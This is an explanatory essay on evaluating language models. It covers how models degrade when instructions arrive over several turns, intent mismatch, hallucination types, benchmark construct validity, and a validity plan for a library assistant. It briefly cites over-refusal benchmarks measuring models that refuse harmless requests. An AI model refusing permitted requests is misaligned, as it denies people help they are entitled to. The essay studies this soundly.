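Spreading out the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The paper concludes that models mostly become less reliable rather than less able. Part of that contrast comes from how the two are measured. In four of the six tasks, a run is either right or wrong, so a model that succeeds in two to eight of ten runs scores 100 on both aptitude and unreliability. If it falls from ten successes to five, its unreliability rises from 0 to 100 while its aptitude stays the same.

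Two messages were enough to cause the problem in a smaller test with two models. Turning down the randomness in sampling hardly helped, because one different word early on can change everything after it. Translation was an exception: models did about as well when the text arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived all at once, presumably because they could translate each part without waiting for the rest.

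### Unreliable models or misread intent?

Laban and Hayashi blame the models' behaviour: they answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong attempts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, replied in February that the cause is a mismatch between how users express what they want and how models interpret it. Write *C* for the conversation, *I* for a possible intent and *R* for a response. Then

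*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) *P*(*I* | *C*), with the sum over all possible intents.

The first factor is how well the model carries out a given intent, and the second is how well it infers the intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that the model fails at the second. A model trained to be helpful guesses what an average user would want, and may then take the user's next fragment as approval of that guess.

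To test this, they put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. It read the conversation, wrote out one complete request and passed that to the assistant. The mediator's instructions came from comparing failed conversations with complete requests that had worked. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 with complete instructions, 48.5 with the instructions spread across the conversation and 72.6 with the mediator. (The four task scores behind the 92.7 average 91.1.) For GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the score from 53.6 to 73.9. A memory system that stored the user's facts reached only 56.5, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

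However, the mediator both stated the user's intent and kept the assistant from seeing its own earlier answers, so either change could explain the mediator's success.

Laban and Hayashi's table separates them better. The joined message and the final restatement both give the model every piece together, but only the restatement leaves the earlier conversation in place. For GPT-4o, restating everything raised the score from 59.1 to 76.6, and removing the earlier conversation as well raised it to 90.9. The gains for GPT-4o-mini were 16 and 18 points. On this rough reckoning, each explanation accounts for about half of the loss. (The restatement also gave the model an extra attempt, which may exaggerate the first gain.)

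Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That is true when someone never says which item they mean, but these test conversations do contain the information by the end, since joining the pieces worked.

### Newer models and changing requests

The effect persists in newer models, though its pattern has changed. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) uses conversations in which users revealed details gradually, revised them or switched to a related task. Every conversation ended at a question from an existing test, so the original answer key still applied. The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-5.5 got right when each kind of change happened twice.

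| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Gradual revealing now lowers maths scores by only three points, which suggests that better models do help, although these users held back less than Laban and Hayashi's did. It still lowers search scores by 19 points. The software column is based on only 50 tasks, so a four-point difference there is two tasks.

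Tack and colleagues also tested whether models could state the user's current request. In maths conversations, GPT-5.1 stated it correctly 82% of the time after the user switched tasks twice, compared with 98% after two gradual reveals. On database queries with switches, restating the correct request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%. It scored 80% with a single message, so misread intent seems to explain most of the 15-point loss.

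*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran Laban and Hayashi's tasks with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points when the instructions arrived in pieces, and GPT-4o lost 19.3.

### When the assistant searches documents

A search adds another place where wording matters. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, used the same three basic conditions in September to test ten models with seven search methods and with no search. They cut 750 questions into clues, such as "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". Then they split the total loss in two:

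full − spread = (full − joined) + (joined − spread).

The first bracket is the loss from rewording, and the second is the further loss from spreading the clues over several turns. The figures below are in points out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. A negative number is a gain.

| Search method | Loss from rewording | Loss from spreading over turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
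| BM25, which matches words | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense search, which compares embeddings | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG, which first picks out names | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

BM25 lost most from the rewording but recovered some of that loss over several turns, because each new message gave it another chance to find the evidence. The rewording hardly affected HippoRAG, which lost more from the spreading across turns. A team that saw only the totals might try to fix the wrong part of either system.

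When the search used all the user's messages so far, the relative loss averaged 11.7% over the seven search methods, and unreliability rose by 47%. When it used only the latest message, the average loss was 16.3%. Even when the search had retrieved every supporting passage for both versions of a conversation, the spread-out version scored 11.6 points lower. The library therefore can't assume that the assistant used a rule just because the search found it.

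### Earlier replies as causes

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause its mistakes. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model generate the last one again. On tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes, this fixed 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Function calls improved and programming got worse, perhaps because earlier code is often worth keeping. Replacing earlier replies is therefore a useful way to test whether they caused a failure, but it is risky as a general fix.

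They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where spreading out the instruction had done harm. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, and in two-thirds of those, several different replacements did, so the harm often couldn't be traced to a single reply. How close a reply was to the end made almost no difference, so the latest suspicious reply isn't necessarily the best place to look.

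The 63.7% figure needs a control, because some failed conversations would succeed when re-run even without an edit. Each failed conversation had about six replies to replace. If a plain re-run succeeded just 10% of the time, at least one of six would succeed in 47% of conversations, even if no edit helped. Li and colleagues therefore compared 219 edited re-runs on one model with unedited ones. The edit improved 57, worsened 35 and made no difference to 127. The edits helped on average, but this result is much weaker than 63.7%. The library's 20 runs with the original wording are the same kind of control.

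*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that in real conversations, replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left response quality unchanged. If so, a summary may change the conversation less than "Acknowledged" would, but it can repeat the original mistake.

### Errors that survive rewording

Rewording a question, which metamorphic tests use to find errors, can also help diagnose a known error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (October 2026) proposed such a test. If the model answers correctly under some equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from people who say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If the model gets every version wrong and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

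Kim, Gal and colleagues tested two small models on factual questions. Using ten rewordings of each question, they classed 62% of errors as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations, and the rest as cases where the model expressed doubt. About ten rewordings gave much the same labels as 30. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, while other methods corrected almost none. The researchers recommend rewording a question before giving the model outside information, because rewording takes little effort and may show that the model already has the answer.

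A confabulation is reclassified as a semantic illusion if someone later finds a wording that gets a correct answer, so the 36% is only an upper limit on errors where the knowledge is out of reach. One correct answer is also weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. For a question like the library's, staff should count how many wordings succeed, not just check whether any does.

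Persistent failure is just as easy to misread when the question is underspecified. If ten rewordings all keep "it", the assistant might answer every one about the card, even when it has the loan rule. Staff using this test would classify the error as a confabulation and might add a rule that the assistant already has. Replacing "it" with "the book" can reveal that the assistant misunderstood what "it" referred to, because the new wording adds information and so isn't equivalent to the others.

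### Research questions with details missing

The reverse experiment is to remove information from a clear question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* with three research agents, which search the literature and write long answers with citations. They first collected 176 cases in which researchers had added information to a question after an unsatisfactory answer. The additions concerned scope (such as a place or period), technical terms or preferences about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and scored the answers against the complete question.

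With all three kinds removed, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test. Citations supported the agents' claims about as often as before, with no statistically significant change. In one case, a question about using a drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy lost its reference to tonsillectomy. The answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

The agents usually didn't notice that details were missing, and they seldom asked for them. GPT-5.4 asked most often, for 18% of the questions in one test with all three kinds of detail removed. The lower scores don't mean that the agents answered the shortened questions badly, because an excellent answer to the question as asked could still fail criteria written for details that the agent never saw.

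Removing detail didn't always do harm. When "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", one agent still discussed the right substances, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. So the library should check whether a missing detail changes the answer before deciding that its absence caused the error.

### What a successful re-run can miss

Most of these experiments used simulated users, which behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

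Laban and Hayashi think their results probably understate the problem, because their simulated users always supplied all the information in the end. But Liu and colleagues point out that those users also let wrong assumptions pass. A real user may correct the assistant by writing "No, I meant the book", so the 39% is a poor guide to how much real users lose.

Edits can also produce conversations that nobody would have. If staff correct the assistant's first reply and replay the rest, the reader will still object to a mistake that is no longer there. Staff should stop the replay at the first message that the edit makes implausible. Replies that all read "Acknowledged" are also unnatural, and much shorter than the originals. Li and colleagues checked the effect of length by repeating the word until each replacement matched the original reply's length, and the average gain was almost the same.

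Laban and Hayashi advise users who are stuck to ask the assistant to summarize everything they have told it, then take the summary to a new conversation. This is sensible advice, but it can fix the problem without revealing the cause, because it restates the request, removes the earlier answers and draws a new random response all at once.

The library's 19 correct answers out of 20 don't show whether the assistant ignored the account page or the software never sent it, because naming the book would help in either case. Staff can check the log to see whether the model received the page. If the model didn't receive it, they can leave "it" in the reader's message, add the page and run the assistant another 20 times. If about 19 answers are then correct, the library should repair the software, and readers can go on writing "it".

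## Checking that the evaluation measures more than intuition

The library's staff counted 19 correct answers out of 20 by applying a standard that a colleague had written. If the standard is wrong, the raters' labels, the judge model's scores and the corrections to those scores are probably wrong too. Written out as an argument, the problem is this:

1. A score is evidence that answers are correct only if something shows that it tracks correctness.
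2. The library checks the judge's scores against human labels, the labels against a rubric, and the rubric against its author's sense of what a correct answer would be.
3. Nothing checks the author's sense.
4. The score is therefore evidence only of what its author finds correct.

Asking a panel of librarians to approve the rubric wouldn't solve this, because they would rely on their own sense of correctness. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the "infinite frustration" of relating every criterion to some more ultimate standard. Readers who see human judgement as a measuring instrument will reject the third premise, since other evidence can check an instrument. The step from that premise to the conclusion will be rejected by anyone who thinks competent speakers partly determine what words mean.

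### Two views of human judgement

On the first view, people detect correctness roughly as skin detects heat. Cronbach and Meehl use the example of temperature, an idea that arose because some objects feel hotter than others. A column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness, but its expansion matched people's sensations, and different observers agreed on the readings. It also revealed regularities that touch could not, such as samples of the same material melting at almost the same reading. People now trust the thermometer over the hand, but they would never have adopted it if the two had disagreed from the start. Similarly, the library can start from a librarian's sense of a correct answer and later let better evidence overrule it.

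The second view comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which argues that people can communicate only if they agree in their judgements as well as their definitions. Two librarians who define "late" identically but call different books late don't mean the same thing by the word. Wittgenstein adds that a procedure counts as measuring partly because it gives fairly constant results. People eventually run out of reasons for applying a rule in a particular way and simply apply it as they do, so the regress ends in a shared practice. On this view, "unless another reader has reserved it" means that a reservation prevents renewal if nearly all competent speakers understand it that way.

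Relying on raters' agreement doesn't let a majority decide the facts. Wittgenstein answered that objection by saying that people agree in the language they use, and what they say in it is true or false. Renewal doesn't cancel a fine just because every rater believes it does.

The second view also offers little reassurance to an author who works alone. Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns, but who has no way to check that it is the same sensation. He says that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so it makes no sense to call the diarist right. Other people can read a rubric, so it isn't private in this way, but an author who never lets anyone else apply it has a similar problem.

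Two later arguments, both from *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (Putnam, 1975), affect whose judgement counts. The first is that people can use a word correctly while relying on experts to identify what it refers to. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but the two words still referred to different trees when Putnam used them. Most people who wear gold rings likewise rely on experts to tell what is gold. Putnam calls this reliance the division of linguistic labour. The second argument is that even a whole community can misapply a word. If people in 1750 had been shown a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up, they might well have called it water, and they would have been mistaken.

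*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who tells a doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. If his community had always used "arthritis" for such ailments as well, he could have expressed a different belief with the same words, and the correction would not have applied. A person can therefore be wrong about what a word means, because the community's usage helps to define it. At the library, a lay rater who thinks that "reserved" covers books set aside for a display should defer to the librarians.

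The two views can lead to different conclusions when raters' judgements conflict with outcomes. Suppose all the raters agree that an answer states the reservation rule, but a third of the readers who receive it still try to renew reserved books. If judgement is an instrument, the raters' judgements and the readers' behaviour are conflicting measurements, and the judgements may be the less accurate. If usage determines meaning, the raters may have described the answer correctly, and the readers may have skimmed it.

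Usage determines what the answer means, the loan rules determine whether it is true, and only evidence about readers can show what they understood. Readers are competent speakers too, so on the second view their usage also helps determine the meaning. If many careful readers take "in demand" to mean popular, raters who took it to mean reserved have described only their own usage.

### Turning validity into tests that can fail

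Construct validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures the concept it is said to measure. Psychologists needed the idea for attributes such as anxiety, which no single observation defines. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition.

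To choose between these interpretations, a researcher works out what else each would predict. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the students are. If it measures ambition, its scores should correlate with career aims. Finding only the first correlation supports the anxiety interpretation but doesn't prove it.

Correlations can sometimes put rough limits on validity. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is by definition independent of creativity. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit on the share that reflects creativity is 0.60², or 36%. That share then lies between 36% and 84%.

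The library can't apply this directly to answer length, because complete answers tend to be longer, so length isn't independent of correctness. It has to compare answers that have the same content but differ in length.

For the library's evaluation, construct validity leads to five predictions, any of which could turn out false:

- **Coverage:** the test questions and criteria include the kinds of question and error that matter to readers.
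- **Agreement:** the score agrees with other measures of correctness. Psychologists call this convergent validity.
- **Difference:** the score agrees less with measures of other things, such as length or fluency. This is discriminant validity.
- **Sensitivity to errors:** the verdict changes when someone makes a correct answer wrong and leaves everything else alone.
- **Prediction:** people who receive answers that pass understand more, or act more successfully, than people who receive answers that fail.

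Cronbach and Meehl also describe a way to check a test by looking at the effects of coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test may well measure something real. If it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure of what pupils can do. Whenever developers use the evaluation to improve the assistant, the library should likewise check whether readers become better informed. If only the score rises, that counts against the evaluation.

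### How often benchmarks come with evidence

Many published evaluations offer little evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 for new tests of language models. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers accepted 445 of them. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

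| Evidence | Benchmarks with it | Number without it |
|---|---|---|
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | about 207 |
| Comparison with benchmarks of similar concepts | 35.2% | about 288 |
| Comparison with human performance | 32.4% | about 301 |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | about 306 |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | about 374 |

The first row is generous because the reviewers accepted fairly light evidence, such as a suggestion that a benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 39% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are easy to obtain.

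Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. The review's recommendations mistakenly apply the 47.8% to all the benchmarks, for which the correct figure is about 37%. Contested definitions are not necessarily bad, but they mean that two benchmarks of "reasoning" may measure different things.

The reviewers' judgements were uncertain. When two of them assessed the same 46 papers, their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, so the percentages could be off by several points, though probably not by enough to change the general result. Psychology has a similar problem. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers measure construct validity the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

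### When the format predicts the ranking

A benchmark with plenty of data can still measure something other than its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too similar and four that were sensitive to output format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders, and −1 means opposite orders.

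If benchmarks measure the concepts in their names, two tests of reasoning should rank models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge do. But tests of different capabilities often correlated about as strongly as tests of the same capability. Tests of the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often correlated weakly or not at all.

Using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues then tested whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicted how strongly two rankings correlated. The figures are regression coefficients, and larger ones mean a stronger association.

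| How they grouped formats | Shared format | Shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text with a judge model | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| With a judge model, or without one | 0.526 | −0.058 |

In the second comparison, knowing that a judge model scored both benchmarks helped predict how similar their rankings were, but knowing that both claimed to measure the same concept did not. For example, the ranking from one multiple-choice refusal benchmark was closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with free answers.

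The exact coefficients should be treated with some caution. These benchmarks weren't designed to present every concept in every format, so the effects of concept and format are hard to separate. The result still gives evaluators a good reason to test for an effect of format.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is the clearest single case. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that is merely poor at reasoning. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy had a correlation 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so buyers who compare these scores may mainly be comparing how well the models reason.

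The same method can also help validate a benchmark. OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and its rankings of models were much closer to those of other over-refusal tests than to those of any capability test.

Good tests of the same concept can correlate weakly, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Tests can also correlate strongly just because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that statistical methods for extracting "capabilities" from benchmark scores often produce a stand-in for model size. The library would therefore learn little from finding that its score ranks large models above small ones.

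It would learn more from measuring two qualities in two ways, an approach that Desai and colleagues adapted from a 1959 framework by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske. Suppose people and the judge model each rate the same library answers for correctness and for fluency, with these invented results:

| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Correctness by people and correctness by the judge | 0.45 |
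| Fluency by people and fluency by the judge | 0.55 |
| Correctness by people and fluency by people | 0.30 |
| Correctness by the judge and fluency by the judge | 0.70 |

The judge's correctness ratings follow its own fluency ratings more closely than they follow people's correctness ratings. This gives the library good reason to suspect that the judge is partly rewarding smooth writing. Without the other three figures, the library might have thought the 0.45 respectable.

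### When the model is right and the user is not

An evaluation that measures what a model knows may not predict how well the model helps people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 UK adults were given medical scenarios to deal with as if they were at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

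The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. In each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which produced 600 responses per group.

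The models did well when they received the whole scenario directly. Much of that success had disappeared by the time participants gave their answers.

| Where the researchers looked | How often a relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Conversation between participant and model | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% for every model |

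The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the correct course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate.

The table shows two separate losses. One is that some relevant conditions never came up in the conversation, often because the model had too little information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and more of it came out later in only seven of those.

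Participants left other conditions that came up out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these suggestions were right, so people ignoring good advice doesn't fully explain the omissions. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than the models' suggestions as a whole. A rater who checked only whether a reply mentioned the right condition would have passed many replies that left the user unable to identify it.

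Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well in different scenarios than people did.

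The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024, so the gap may be a different size with current systems. A response also counted as successful if it named any one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. These limits affect the figures more than the method, and a library could use the same random assignment and control group to test any assistant.

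### When the result is right and the explanation is not

A test of the final result can also miss an error in the part of an answer that the user asked about. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a case from October 2026. They had language models play users with different needs and tested 20 assistants on tasks including programming. One task was to take every run of neighbouring numbers in a list, up to a certain length, and add up the largest and smallest number in each run.

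Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that passed all the tests. The simulated user didn't understand the counting formula and asked for a small worked example in everyday terms. The assistant used the list 3, 1, 2 with runs of at most two numbers, and correctly got a total of 19.

The code and the total were right, but the assistant's explanation of one step was wrong. For the 3 at the start of the list, the formula begins with three possible runs and subtracts one, which leaves "3" and "3, 1". The assistant said that the subtraction removed the full list, "3, 1, 2", for being too long. It actually removes a run that would begin before the start of the list. The length limit had already excluded the full list. Someone who learned the formula from this explanation could easily get it wrong in the next program.

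Deng and colleagues chose this case deliberately, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. They report that in 43.8% of 4,594 coding conversations with a passing program, at least one of the user's needs was partly or wholly unmet. These needs include things like a supportive tone, so the figure is not a rate of wrong explanations. But it shows that passing the tests was a poor guide to whether users got the help they asked for.

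The library's equivalent is an assistant that renews the right book but wrongly tells the reader that the fine is gone. The assistant would pass a check of the new due date in the library's database. If the evaluation claims to measure whether answers are correct, it has to cover what the assistant tells the reader as well as what it does.

### A validity plan for the library

The limits in this invented plan are only examples. The library should set its own before seeing any results, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

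| Prediction | What the library does | Result that counts against the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sort 200 randomly chosen chats by kind of question and look for errors that no criterion covers | A kind of question makes up more than 5% of chats but is missing from the test |
| Agreement | Have two librarians who haven't seen the form decide which of 100 answers they would correct at the desk | They would correct more than a tenth of the answers that the form passes |
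| Difference | Write longer, shorter, smoother and clumsier versions of 50 answers with the same content | The verdict changes for more than three of the 50 |
| Sensitivity to errors | Plant one error in each of 90 correct answers: 30 omissions, 30 false claims about fines and 30 answers about the wrong item | The evaluation misses more than three errors of any one kind |
| Prediction | Show readers different answers at random and test what they would do | Readers understand answers that pass no better than answers that fail |

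Someone other than the rubric's author should plant the errors, preferably by copying mistakes from earlier chats, because the author will tend to plant errors that the rubric already covers. The evaluation should also score the 90 original answers, because a judge that failed everything would catch every planted error. Even if the evaluation catches all 30 planted omissions, it could still miss up to about 10% of such errors in general, at 95% confidence. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a capable assistant's own mistakes.

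For the last test, the library could ask 200 readers to imagine that their book is two days late and that someone else has reserved it. Half see the answer "Yes, you can renew an overdue book if nobody else has reserved it." The other half see "You can renew it unless it's in demand." Everyone then says whether they could keep the book. Suppose 86 of the first 100 correctly say no, but only 62 of the second 100 do. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 36.

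If the raters had passed both answers, this result would count against the evaluation, especially how they applied the third criterion, whether a reader would learn of any reservation. A third group should see only the library's ordinary web page about renewals. Without this group, the library could learn which answer is better but not whether the assistant helps at all.

The library should test understanding rather than satisfaction. In one of Deng and colleagues' finance cases, a simulated client wanted short advice about dividing an inheritance. GPT-6 Sol met all the client's needs but earned only 5 of 109 points on the expert rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned all 109 points, but its second reply was more than twice as long as the client wanted. Measuring satisfaction alone would have favoured GPT-6 Sol.

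A failed prediction can have several causes. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, when two measures of the same thing disagree, the fault may lie in either measure or in the concept itself. If the desk librarians would correct many answers that pass, the form's criteria may be too loose, the librarians may be too strict, or the form may define "correct" differently than the librarians do. Staff have to read the disputed answers to find out which.

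### Outcomes need interpretation too

A sceptic can object that tests on users still depend on someone's judgment. A reader who doesn't renew a book may have misunderstood the answer or may have finished the book. A librarian has to write the answer key for the question about the reserved book. Even in the medical trial, three doctors decided which course of action was right. Somebody has to interpret every outcome before it counts as evidence of correctness, so the regress seems to start again.

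The objection is right that someone has to interpret every check. But the regress argument works only if every check also depends on the same person's sense of what is correct. Checks that depend on different things tend to fail in different ways, and Deng and colleagues' programming cases include several examples.

In one case, the assistant tidied up a working program at the user's request. The simulated user accepted the new version and the judge model gave it full marks, but the program crashed when run on the first public example because one instruction no longer supplied a required value.

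In another case, the grading software rearranged submitted programs before running them, which broke some valid ones. Correcting two faults in the software turned 29 of 33 failures into passes. Before the correction, one assistant seemed to do 30 percentage points worse with users who wanted detailed, carefully labelled code than with users who wanted simpler code. Afterwards, the gap was one point. In the case of the counting formula, the program and the total were both right, and only tracing the formula step by step revealed the mistake.

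How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same wrong answers as the first. Suppose raters miss 20% of wrong answers and a test with readers misses 30%. If the two fail independently, 6% of wrong answers (0.20 × 0.30) will get past both. If the reader test misses every wrong answer that the raters miss, 20% will get past both, and the reader test adds nothing. The library can estimate the overlap by running both checks on the same planted errors.

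Evaluators should also trace where each check gets its information. If the rubric, the raters' rule sheet and the answer key for the reader test all come from an outdated copy of the loan rules, they will agree closely but share the same errors. If a reader follows the approved answer and the website refuses the renewal, that exposes an error none of the three could catch.
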